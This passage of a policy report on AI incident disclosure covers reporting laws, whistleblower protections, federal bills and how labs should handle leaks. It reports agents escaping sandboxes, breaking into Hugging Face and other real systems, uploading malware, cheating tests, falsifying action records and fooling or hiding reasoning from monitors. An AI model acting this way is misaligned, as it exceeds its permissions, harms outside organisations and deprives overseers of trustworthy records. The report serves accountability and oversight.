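None of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the leak of the Mythos draft, because a leaked draft does not cause the harms they list. That is reasonable, since a confidential report to an emergency office would add little once the news is public. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, so a developer may refuse to comment on a leaked warning but may not falsely call the model harmless. A listed company, as Anthropic now is, would also have to consider Regulation FD if its own staff had selectively disclosed the information.

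Unapproved use of a hosted model is also mostly outside the state laws. The Discord group used Mythos Preview without touching its weights, and reportedly did no harm with it. Even if an intruder used such a model to cause one person's death, the clause about weights would not apply and the harm would be far below the catastrophic threshold. Whether the EU code covers unapproved use depends on the meaning of "serious". Hobbyists using a contractor's login for web design probably would not qualify, but criminals using one to search for unpatched flaws might. The developer would have to check its logs to tell which had happened.

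The rules differ most over stolen weights. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the weights of a model covered by the EU, California and New York rules. It must report the theft under the EU code by 6 March but owes neither state a report. On 10 March it learns that criminals have used the copy in an attack on a hospital and that a patient has died. New York's deadline is now 13 March, the EU's deadline for reporting the death is 20 March and California's is 25 March. If more patients are in immediate danger, California requires the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, by 11 March.

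The developer might never learn about the hospital, because it has no logs of what people do with stolen weights. The state laws therefore make the duty to report depend on a fact that the developer would have difficulty discovering. Even if the developer does discover it, the warning comes too late for the first victims.

The case for waiting until harm occurs before requiring a report is weak when someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Such thefts should be rare, the developer cannot reverse them, and every day of warning would help defenders. The arguments for waiting are stronger for other incidents. A rule that covered every suspicious login could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, and each report about an unfixed security hole is another document that could leak.

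The EU's rule has gaps too. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists only harms, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that it need not report a theft until the theft causes such harm. Because the Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, a developer whose model is stolen before any release might also argue that the duty to report has not begun, although the code expects signatories to manage serious risks during development as well.

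Other laws may require disclosure when these do not. US securities rules require a listed company to tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The theft of a leading developer's best model would almost certainly be material. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, as Brookings notes. A theft could reveal that a company had not followed its published safety framework, which would expose it to civil penalties even if the theft hurt nobody.

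### Employees who disclose risks

Staff may know about a danger that their employer has no duty to report. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe either exists. The employer may not retaliate or enforce a contract that forbids the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

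A California Legislature analysis calls these protections "enhanced". California already protected employees in general when they reported suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 adds protection for reports of catastrophic dangers that may not involve lawbreaking.

SB 53's protection depends on who receives the information. Suppose a safety tester finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and managers plan to release it without fixing the problem. The tester can take the results to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids it. If the tester gives the same results to a newspaper, SB 53 does not protect them and the company can enforce the agreement. The same limit applies to the staff accounts of unreleased models that became public in November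 2026.

SB 53's new protections cover only the developer's own employees in certain jobs. They therefore also exclude many people who see models early, such as a marketing employee who comes across the test results, an outside contractor, or an employee of a partner company. Some of the people best placed to notice a problem have to rely on older, more general laws.

The RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own, but New York's general whistleblower law covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects them when they tell a supervisor or public body about suspected lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to alert their employer before going to a public body.

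EU law goes further, because the AI Act brings reports of violations under the EU's whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors and people who work for suppliers. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Employers cannot use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights. But the directive covers breaches of the law, so it offers less protection to someone who thinks a lawful release is reckless.

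US federal trade secrets law gives everyone a narrower protection, which is immunity for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. It does not cover publishing the secret. None of these laws would obviously protect someone who opens a model to the public in protest, as the Sora testers did, because that gives people access to the model rather than evidence of a danger.

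### The bills before Congress

Three bills under discussion in December 2026 would replace some of these arrangements with federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

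MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. For OpenAI, this would turn the informal request over GPT-5.6 into a legal requirement. FRONTIER, the least prescriptive of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organisations to verify developers' work, so more people outside the company and the government would need access to models or their test records.

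SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials could then learn about a model months earlier than under the current framework, which starts up to 30 days before trusted partners get access. They would also have more secrets to protect. But evaluators who work on the company's premises may need fewer remote logins, which have been a weakness in past access leaks.

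SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would more clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's network during a test than a thief who deliberately uses stolen weights to break into one.

Federal proposals on incident reporting have changed quickly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would not have required actual harm for an incident to be reportable. A theft of weights would therefore have met its definition more easily than California's. The draft also included whistleblower protections, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that its wording could have overridden the state laws on frontier developers.

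The first version of FRONTIER grew out of that draft. It would have set national standards for incident reports, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described in July. According to Policy Gradients, it would also have overridden new state laws on the subject. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its 24-hour rule or start requiring reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

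Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The White House is moving faster on external audits. Hashim and colleagues reported that its AI task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

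## Unreleased models revealed by incidents, risk reports and staff, July to December 2026

A developer may never publish a system card for a model it keeps for its own use. Outsiders still learned of several such models at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Some of the models had broken into other companies' computers during tests, Anthropic described one in a risk report, and people familiar with both companies' internal debates talked to a reporter.

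### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and stopped an AI agent inside its systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and made its involvement public the next day.

The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but some of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board, exploited flaws in the store to get online, and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

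In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had deactivated and encrypted. Readers of the first statement could reasonably have taken "pre-release" to mean a coming product.

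Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

By then the public knew that the trouble had started well before the attack. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May, and late that month a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a package store outage in early July did not know about the message board. Their repairs accidentally erased it, but OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents had built another by 8 July.

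### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributed about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model that OpenAI never meant to release did nearly all of it.

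OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had found a way to generate the correct strings within hours, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader did not check for this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

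Some agents had also practised falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false outputs, all of which were small trials of this. If later models get better at it, developers will find it harder to reconstruct such an incident.

The investigation had narrow limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript was so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact anything that was not already public, though the investigators stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's response.

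A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing these terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is fair about the investigation's scope, because outsiders have only OpenAI's explanation of why the warning signs in May led to no action. But the investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

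### Anthropic's searches of its own tests

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

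In each case Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The security company Irregular had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal research model.

The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. In July, Anthropic cautiously presented the stop as a sign that newer models might behave better. The stop may have been luck, because Anthropic reported in September that the model usually continued the attack when rerun from various points in the transcript.

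The September assessment also withdrew a broader claim from July, that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. After more experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

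The first search missed the fourth case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the roughly 141,000 transcripts to save time. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those.

Other reports followed within days of Anthropic's first. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing. Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

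### Model 2 in the August risk report

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report that described an unreleased model it called Model 2. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, and this one was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Unlike a system card, a risk report covers models in internal use as well as released ones.

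Anthropic judged Model 2 "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, though worse in some areas, in a passage quoted by *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress.

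Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

The draft announcement of Claude Mythos that Anthropic exposed in March had also described a stronger unreleased model, but with much less to go on:

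| | Mythos draft, March 2026 | Risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A claim of "dramatically higher" scores, without figures | Scores on internal tests, compared with those of earlier models |
| Context | A product announcement with a warning about cyberattacks | A long account of risks, safeguards and past failures, including doubts about the tests |
| Timing | Came out when a reporter found it, 12 days before launch | Came out when Anthropic chose, describing the position on 15 July |

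Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". An investor reading the Mythos draft in March had no comparable statement about the company's uncertainty.

Anthropic also admitted in the report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations with Claude. The Next Web covered this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but most coverage passed over it and led with the risk rating and Model 2.

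Planned reports also have weaknesses. The cut-off for Anthropic's report was 15 July, eight days before the company started finding the break-ins. thezvi argued that Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaving models was hard to reconcile with its failure to notice those break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic also wrote the report itself, and the trust that can request an outside review had not requested one.

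Reviewers can at least test an argument that a company sets out in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February edition and noted that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, an objection nobody could have raised from a two-line claim in a leaked announcement.

Even so, two published accounts of why Anthropic was withholding Model 2 differed from each other and from what the company told Axios. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) cited safety concerns. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) called the model "upcoming" and said it had not finished its pre-release tests.

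### Staff who spoke to Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

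Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them for particular fields. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. SB 53 does not protect employees who take that complaint to the press.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training (the first stage of training) for a recent model to do more security work. In the replies Axios quoted, neither spokesperson disputed that much stronger models existed.

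The article does not identify the models that worried its sources or give test results for them. It also does not say how many sources worked at each company or had used the models themselves. Accounts from two dozen people are enough to show that there is a serious dispute, but they don't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree with them. The headline's description of the models as "too powerful to ever release" also went further than the views of those sources who expected a fix.

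The claim that the models are hard to contain is credible, since OpenAI had failed to contain one in July. It is less clear that this makes a safe release impossible, because companies often run such tests without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that putting a model into ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as a simulation. This resembles what the sources described and suggests that safeguards relying on a model's written reasoning may weaken as models improve.

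Meanwhile, the companies had been advertising some of these abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The public knew what such a model could do in mathematics, but had only anonymous accounts of how it behaved in safety tests.

### Whether secrecy about internal deployment is a risk

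One reason to disclose unreleased models is that they can harm outsiders. Hugging Face was not a customer testing OpenAI's prototype and had no reason to know it existed. If companies start reserving their best models for internal use, as some of Axios's sources proposed, system cards will cover a shrinking share of the models they run. California receives assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use but does not have to publish them.

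The events of July are the best evidence that disclosure can improve safety. Because OpenAI published what had happened, Anthropic searched its own records, found three break-ins and alerted victims who had not noticed them. It then urged other developers to do the same. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in OpenAI's announcement that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

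Earlier disclosure might have helped more. If OpenAI had described the message board in late May, the maker of the package store would have had six weeks to look for the flaws that let agents get online. But the warning had not reached OpenAI's leaders, so they could not have published it. A METR proposal, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, would address this problem by having companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

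Critics of disclosure can reply that partial accounts mislead, as happened several times in the same months. OpenAI's "pre-release model" turned out not to be an upcoming product, and Anthropic retracted part of its July explanation. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

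These examples support prompt corrections more than silence. Anthropic could have published a more accurate report by waiting until September, but either the organisations Claude had broken into would have learned about it two months late, or the public would have had no account while other developers ran similar tests. The three competing explanations for Model 2 did little harm by comparison.

The other objection, that disclosure helps thieves and attackers choose targets, is weak when a developer only confirms that it has a stronger model. Serious thieves already assume that the leading companies have better models than they sell. Anthropic wrote in August that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and a stronger model is presumably a more attractive target. But the names of people with access, the location of the weights or an unpatched flaw would help thieves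 much more, and developers can withhold those details and still publish the rest. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected, and OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the software's maker.

Disclosure can also make companies less willing to allow more of it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings. Investigators will tend to write more lenient reports if the company they are investigating can refuse the next investigation.

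On balance, the argument for openness is strongest when an internal model has harmed someone or exposed a weakness that other developers share, because people can act on the news. It is weaker when the news is only that a powerful model exists. The Axios article falls between these cases because it reported a dispute that the companies had not described so starkly, but gave outside experts nothing to test.

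### Effects on releases

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

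Astra had taken no part in the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the delay to the model's cyber capabilities. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, whereas it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It announced Astra on 3 September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026).

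The incident therefore probably contributed to Astra's delay, but nobody has shown that the publicity did. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July, two days before it told the public, and it would have needed to repair its test systems even if the incident had stayed secret.

OpenAI's disclosure had a clearer effect on Anthropic. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search, and later resumed them with new safeguards. It also asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed and to monitor models in real time. These steps changed how Anthropic prepared its models, but they are not known to have delayed any release.

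No known release changed because of the August risk report or the Axios article either. Anthropic already had no plan to release Model 2 when it published the report, and the pre-training delay it mentioned to Axios had happened before the article came out. OpenAI's prototype also had no release date. Model 2 and the prototype were both already in use when the public heard of them, and the prototype had already caused damage.

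## How labs and evaluators should respond

A developer that discovers a leak can keep its release date and say little, keep the date but publish the evaluation results it already has, pause release or testing, or bring the release forward. The right choice depends mainly on whether outsiders can now use the model. A developer can also combine these responses, for instance by closing one contractor's account and publishing results while all other testers continue.

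### Four responses

Labs usually respond to an information leak by saying little and keeping to their release schedule. Google took down the Gemini 3 Pro model card and launched the model hours later, and in March Anthropic confirmed that it was testing Mythos but gave no launch date. This works when the leaked account is accurate and the leak gives nobody new access to the model. Writing a detailed reply would often take staff away from finishing the tests, and a hurried reply may contain mistakes. Saying little fails when the leaked account is wrong or when other people need to act, for example because an intruder has been searching their software for flaws.

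A developer can instead keep its release date and publish the evidence it has so far. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to maximise transparency by default and to report enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits. In its safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic promised to publish key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models without sensitive details, though the quoted passage sets no deadline. Publishing early is most useful after a leak like the Mythos draft, which contained an alarming claim and no scores. It is harmful if the evidence includes a working jailbreak, the test questions or a list of unpatched flaws. The AI Security Institute's summary of the Canadian advice uses the term "selective disclosure" for withholding such details.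 Publication also does not replace private warnings to software maintainers, who cannot fix a flaw using only a benchmark score.

Pausing makes sense when the developer doesn't yet know how outsiders got in or who else could follow them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an incident response framework for restricting or withdrawing a model after release, and most of the same measures work for a model in testing. But a pause stops work that would make the model safer, as when OpenAI suspended all its Sora testers. Pausing after a blog post leaks stops the same work without fixing any security flaw, and pausing after a weight leak has no effect on the stolen copy. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the factors that discourage developers from taking such measures. For example, a company that pauses alone may lose customers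 to a rival that doesn't.

OpenSSL and the PHP project brought their releases forward because they were releasing the fix. For AI models, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University study, makes a general argument for release: organisations able to run large disinformation or hacking campaigns could probably build a similar model anyway, so a developer should weigh the benefits of release against the harm that weaker actors might do. The argument is stronger after a weight leak, when people who ignore licences have the model and careful researchers do not. But the harms the study expected from weaker actors were spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests. The balance between benefit and harm changes when models can break into well-protected networks. Early general release is reasonable only when preparation is essentially complete, as it presumably was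 when Llama 3.1 405B leaked a day before launch. The parts of a release that help defenders, such as warnings, patches and access for maintainers, can nearly always come sooner.

By default, a developer should publish evidence after an information leak, close specific accounts after an access leak, and speed up the defenders' work after a weight leak. A leak alone does not justify changing the general release date.

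### The order of work after a leak

The order matters because a statement that goes out before anyone knows what leaked will probably need correcting.

1. Establish what got out. Staff should find out which files, logins or weights left the company's control, which version of the model they concern and whether that version had its safeguards. Until the logs rule out outside use, it is safer to assume an access leak.
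2. Cut off access and keep the logs. If an intruder is active, this cannot wait for the first step to finish. The developer should close the smallest set of accounts that is certain to stop the leak, and copy the records before changing anything else. OpenAI's repairs in July accidentally erased its agents' message board. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists measures ranging from restrictions on individual users and limits on the rate of requests to a full shutdown, and calls for preset thresholds and continuous logging to support them.
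3. Tell the people who must act. Software maintainers need the details of any flaw the outsider found. Partners need to check their own accounts, evaluators need to know whether the leak affects their logins, and authorities may be owed a report by a legal deadline. Each message should include what the recipient should do and when the next update will come.
4. Correct false claims with dated, provisional findings. METR acknowledged that a full investigation of misbehaving AI agents could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported, but suggested that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The same applies to leaks. A useful statement separates what the developer has confirmed from what it is still checking, and avoids guesses about the rest.
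5. Recompute the schedule from unfinished work. The developer lists every remaining task, estimates how long each will take and releases the model when the slowest one ends. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, argued for a similar rule without leaks in mind. In their view a model should reach the general public only after enough time for analysis and after it passes a safety standard. Publicity is not a task, so it does not change the date.

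### A worked example

Suppose a developer's model has found 200 flaws in other people's software. The maintainers have fixed 60 and fix 5 more each day, so the remaining 140 need 28 days. The developer plans to release the model in 21 days, when 35 flaws will still be open. Its misuse filters need all 21 of those days, and outside testers need 10 more. If the three tasks run side by side, the release date should be

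T = max(140 ÷ 5, 21, 10) = 28 days.

The plan was therefore already a week too short before anything leaked. Releasing on day 21 would expose the open flaws to every user of the model for 35 + 30 + … + 5 = 140 flaw-days, even if everyone installed each patch immediately. The developer could defend day 21 if the maintainers had left the least serious flaws until last, but it would have to show this from the list of flaws.

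Suppose a reporter now finds the draft announcement. The three tasks still take the same amount of time. The developer should confirm what is true in the draft, publish its finished test results and the number of flaws still open, and keep the list of flaws secret. It should also move the release to day 28 and give the unfixed flaws as the reason, or people will attribute the change to the leak. If it released the model the next morning instead, the exposure would be 140 + 135 + … + 5 = 2,030 flaw-days.

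Suppose instead that an outsider uses a tester's login for three days before the developer closes it. On those days 140, 135 and 130 of the listed flaws are open, for a total of 405 flaw-days. According to the logs, the outsider found ten flaws, five of them new to the developer. At the end of day 3, the maintainers have 125 flaws left from the original list plus the five new ones. Fixing these 130 flaws takes another 26 days, which moves the release to day 29.

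The outsider still knows about those ten flaws after losing access. If the maintainers fix those flaws first, they finish on day 5, and the flaws stay open for another 15 flaw-days in total, compared with 255 if they are fixed last. The maintainers need logs to know which ten to fix first.

Replacing all the testers' logins takes three days, so their work ends on day 13 and doesn't affect the release. If the developer instead suspended every tester for a 25-day investigation, their work would end on day 35. The pause would delay the release by six days, compared with one day for the leak itself.

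In the last version, a thief copies the weights and has the model for the full 28 days, an exposure of 2,030 flaw-days. The developer can reduce that only by getting the flaws fixed faster. If it gives maintainers the model and pays for more engineers, and they fix 10 flaws a day, they finish in 14 days, which cuts the exposure to 1,050 flaw-days and leaves the filters as the slowest task.

| | Exposure of listed flaws to outsiders before release | Slowest task | Release |
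|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak | None | Fixing flaws | Day 28 |
| Access leak | 405 flaw-days, plus 15 for what the outsider learned | Fixing flaws | Day 29 |
| Weight leak, 5 fixes a day | 2,030 flaw-days | Fixing flaws | Day 28 |
| Weight leak, 10 fixes a day | 1,050 flaw-days | Finishing the filters | Day 21 |

After the weight leak, the model can still come out on the original date because the defenders worked faster. The filters will not stop the thief, but they will limit what everyone else can do with the official version. If the stolen file spreads widely, serious attackers will prefer it to a filtered model, so holding back the official version will protect less. That would weaken the case for waiting beyond day 21, but the developer would still have no good reason to skip the filters.

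### What outside evaluators may say

After a leak, reporters will want to hear from someone other than the developer. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluators could check a leaked claim, but most have signed confidentiality agreements.

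OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers must get written approval before they publish, and the output of models not yet available to the public is confidential. Other information stops being confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the tester. So if a draft announcement leaked, testers could probably discuss its claims but could not reveal whether their own results supported them, even though they are the people best able to correct a false claim.

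METR (2026) described the terms under which it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for secrets but would not try to approve its conclusions, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. METR could publish anything based only on public information without OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

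Some evaluators have terms that give developers less control over what they publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) with no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication and could redact their own non-public information. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also withdraw without a public announcement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, lets developers redact trade secrets but not poor results, and discloses whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

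The UK institute has more discretion over what it publishes, but its policy is cautious. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, planned to publish selected results and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive information. It also kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It described its findings as preliminary, declined to label any system "safe" and took no responsibility for release decisions. Under such a policy, a government body could correct a specific error after a leak without appearing to approve the model.

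Contracts should let an evaluator publish its findings on a developer's claim about a model once that claim is public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as including verification of developers' safety and security claims, and a claim needs checking whether it was leaked or announced. The right could be limited to evaluators that did not cause the leak, and to a short statement on whether their evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is inconclusive. The developer would have perhaps 48 hours to point out trade secrets and dangerous details, but could not veto publication.

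Developers might respond by sharing less with evaluators. That is a real drawback, though four leading companies have already accepted a report they could not veto. Limiting the right to claims the developer itself made or confirmed would help, because an anonymous rumour would then not be enough to make the company's test results public.

Until contracts change, evaluators should give the same answer to every question about unreleased models. In a post on its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warned staff that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. If an evaluator denies having access to three companies' new models and then declines to comment on a fourth, a reporter can guess which one it is testing. Evaluators need to be using this standard reply before a leak, because switching to it afterward would be just as revealing.

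### Reporting tests that are not finished

One objection to publishing early is that unfinished results mislead. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the problem can be. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated unusually often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

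| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It then used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to support the more modest conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. If only the highest figure had leaked, the model would have looked like an astonishing jump, while the lowest alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

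OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of tests that overestimated and underestimated a model's capabilities. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting the test. In a cyberattack test by the UK institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound.

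These examples suggest that evaluators should be slower to publish early reassurance than early warnings. A model may fail a task because it had too little time or the wrong tools, whereas a success that people have checked for cheating shows that the model can do the task. An evaluator that has to report before testing is finished could say that a model has broken into at least three test networks within a stated budget, but should not say that it cannot break into the rest.

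An interim report should state which model version was tested, which safeguards were on, how long the evaluator had access, the budget, and the checks completed. It should also list the remaining tests and the date of the next update. Evaluators sometimes have such a report already. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch, according to Lucas Sato of METR. Corrections need to be as visible as the first version. SecureBio, for example, publishes errata when it finds an error or changes its opinion.

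When a result is too unstable for even a range to be useful, the evaluator should say that it has no reliable estimate. But people will use a leaked score once it is circulating, so a provisional correction that states its limits is usually better than leaving the score unchallenged.

### Whether early publication rewards leakers

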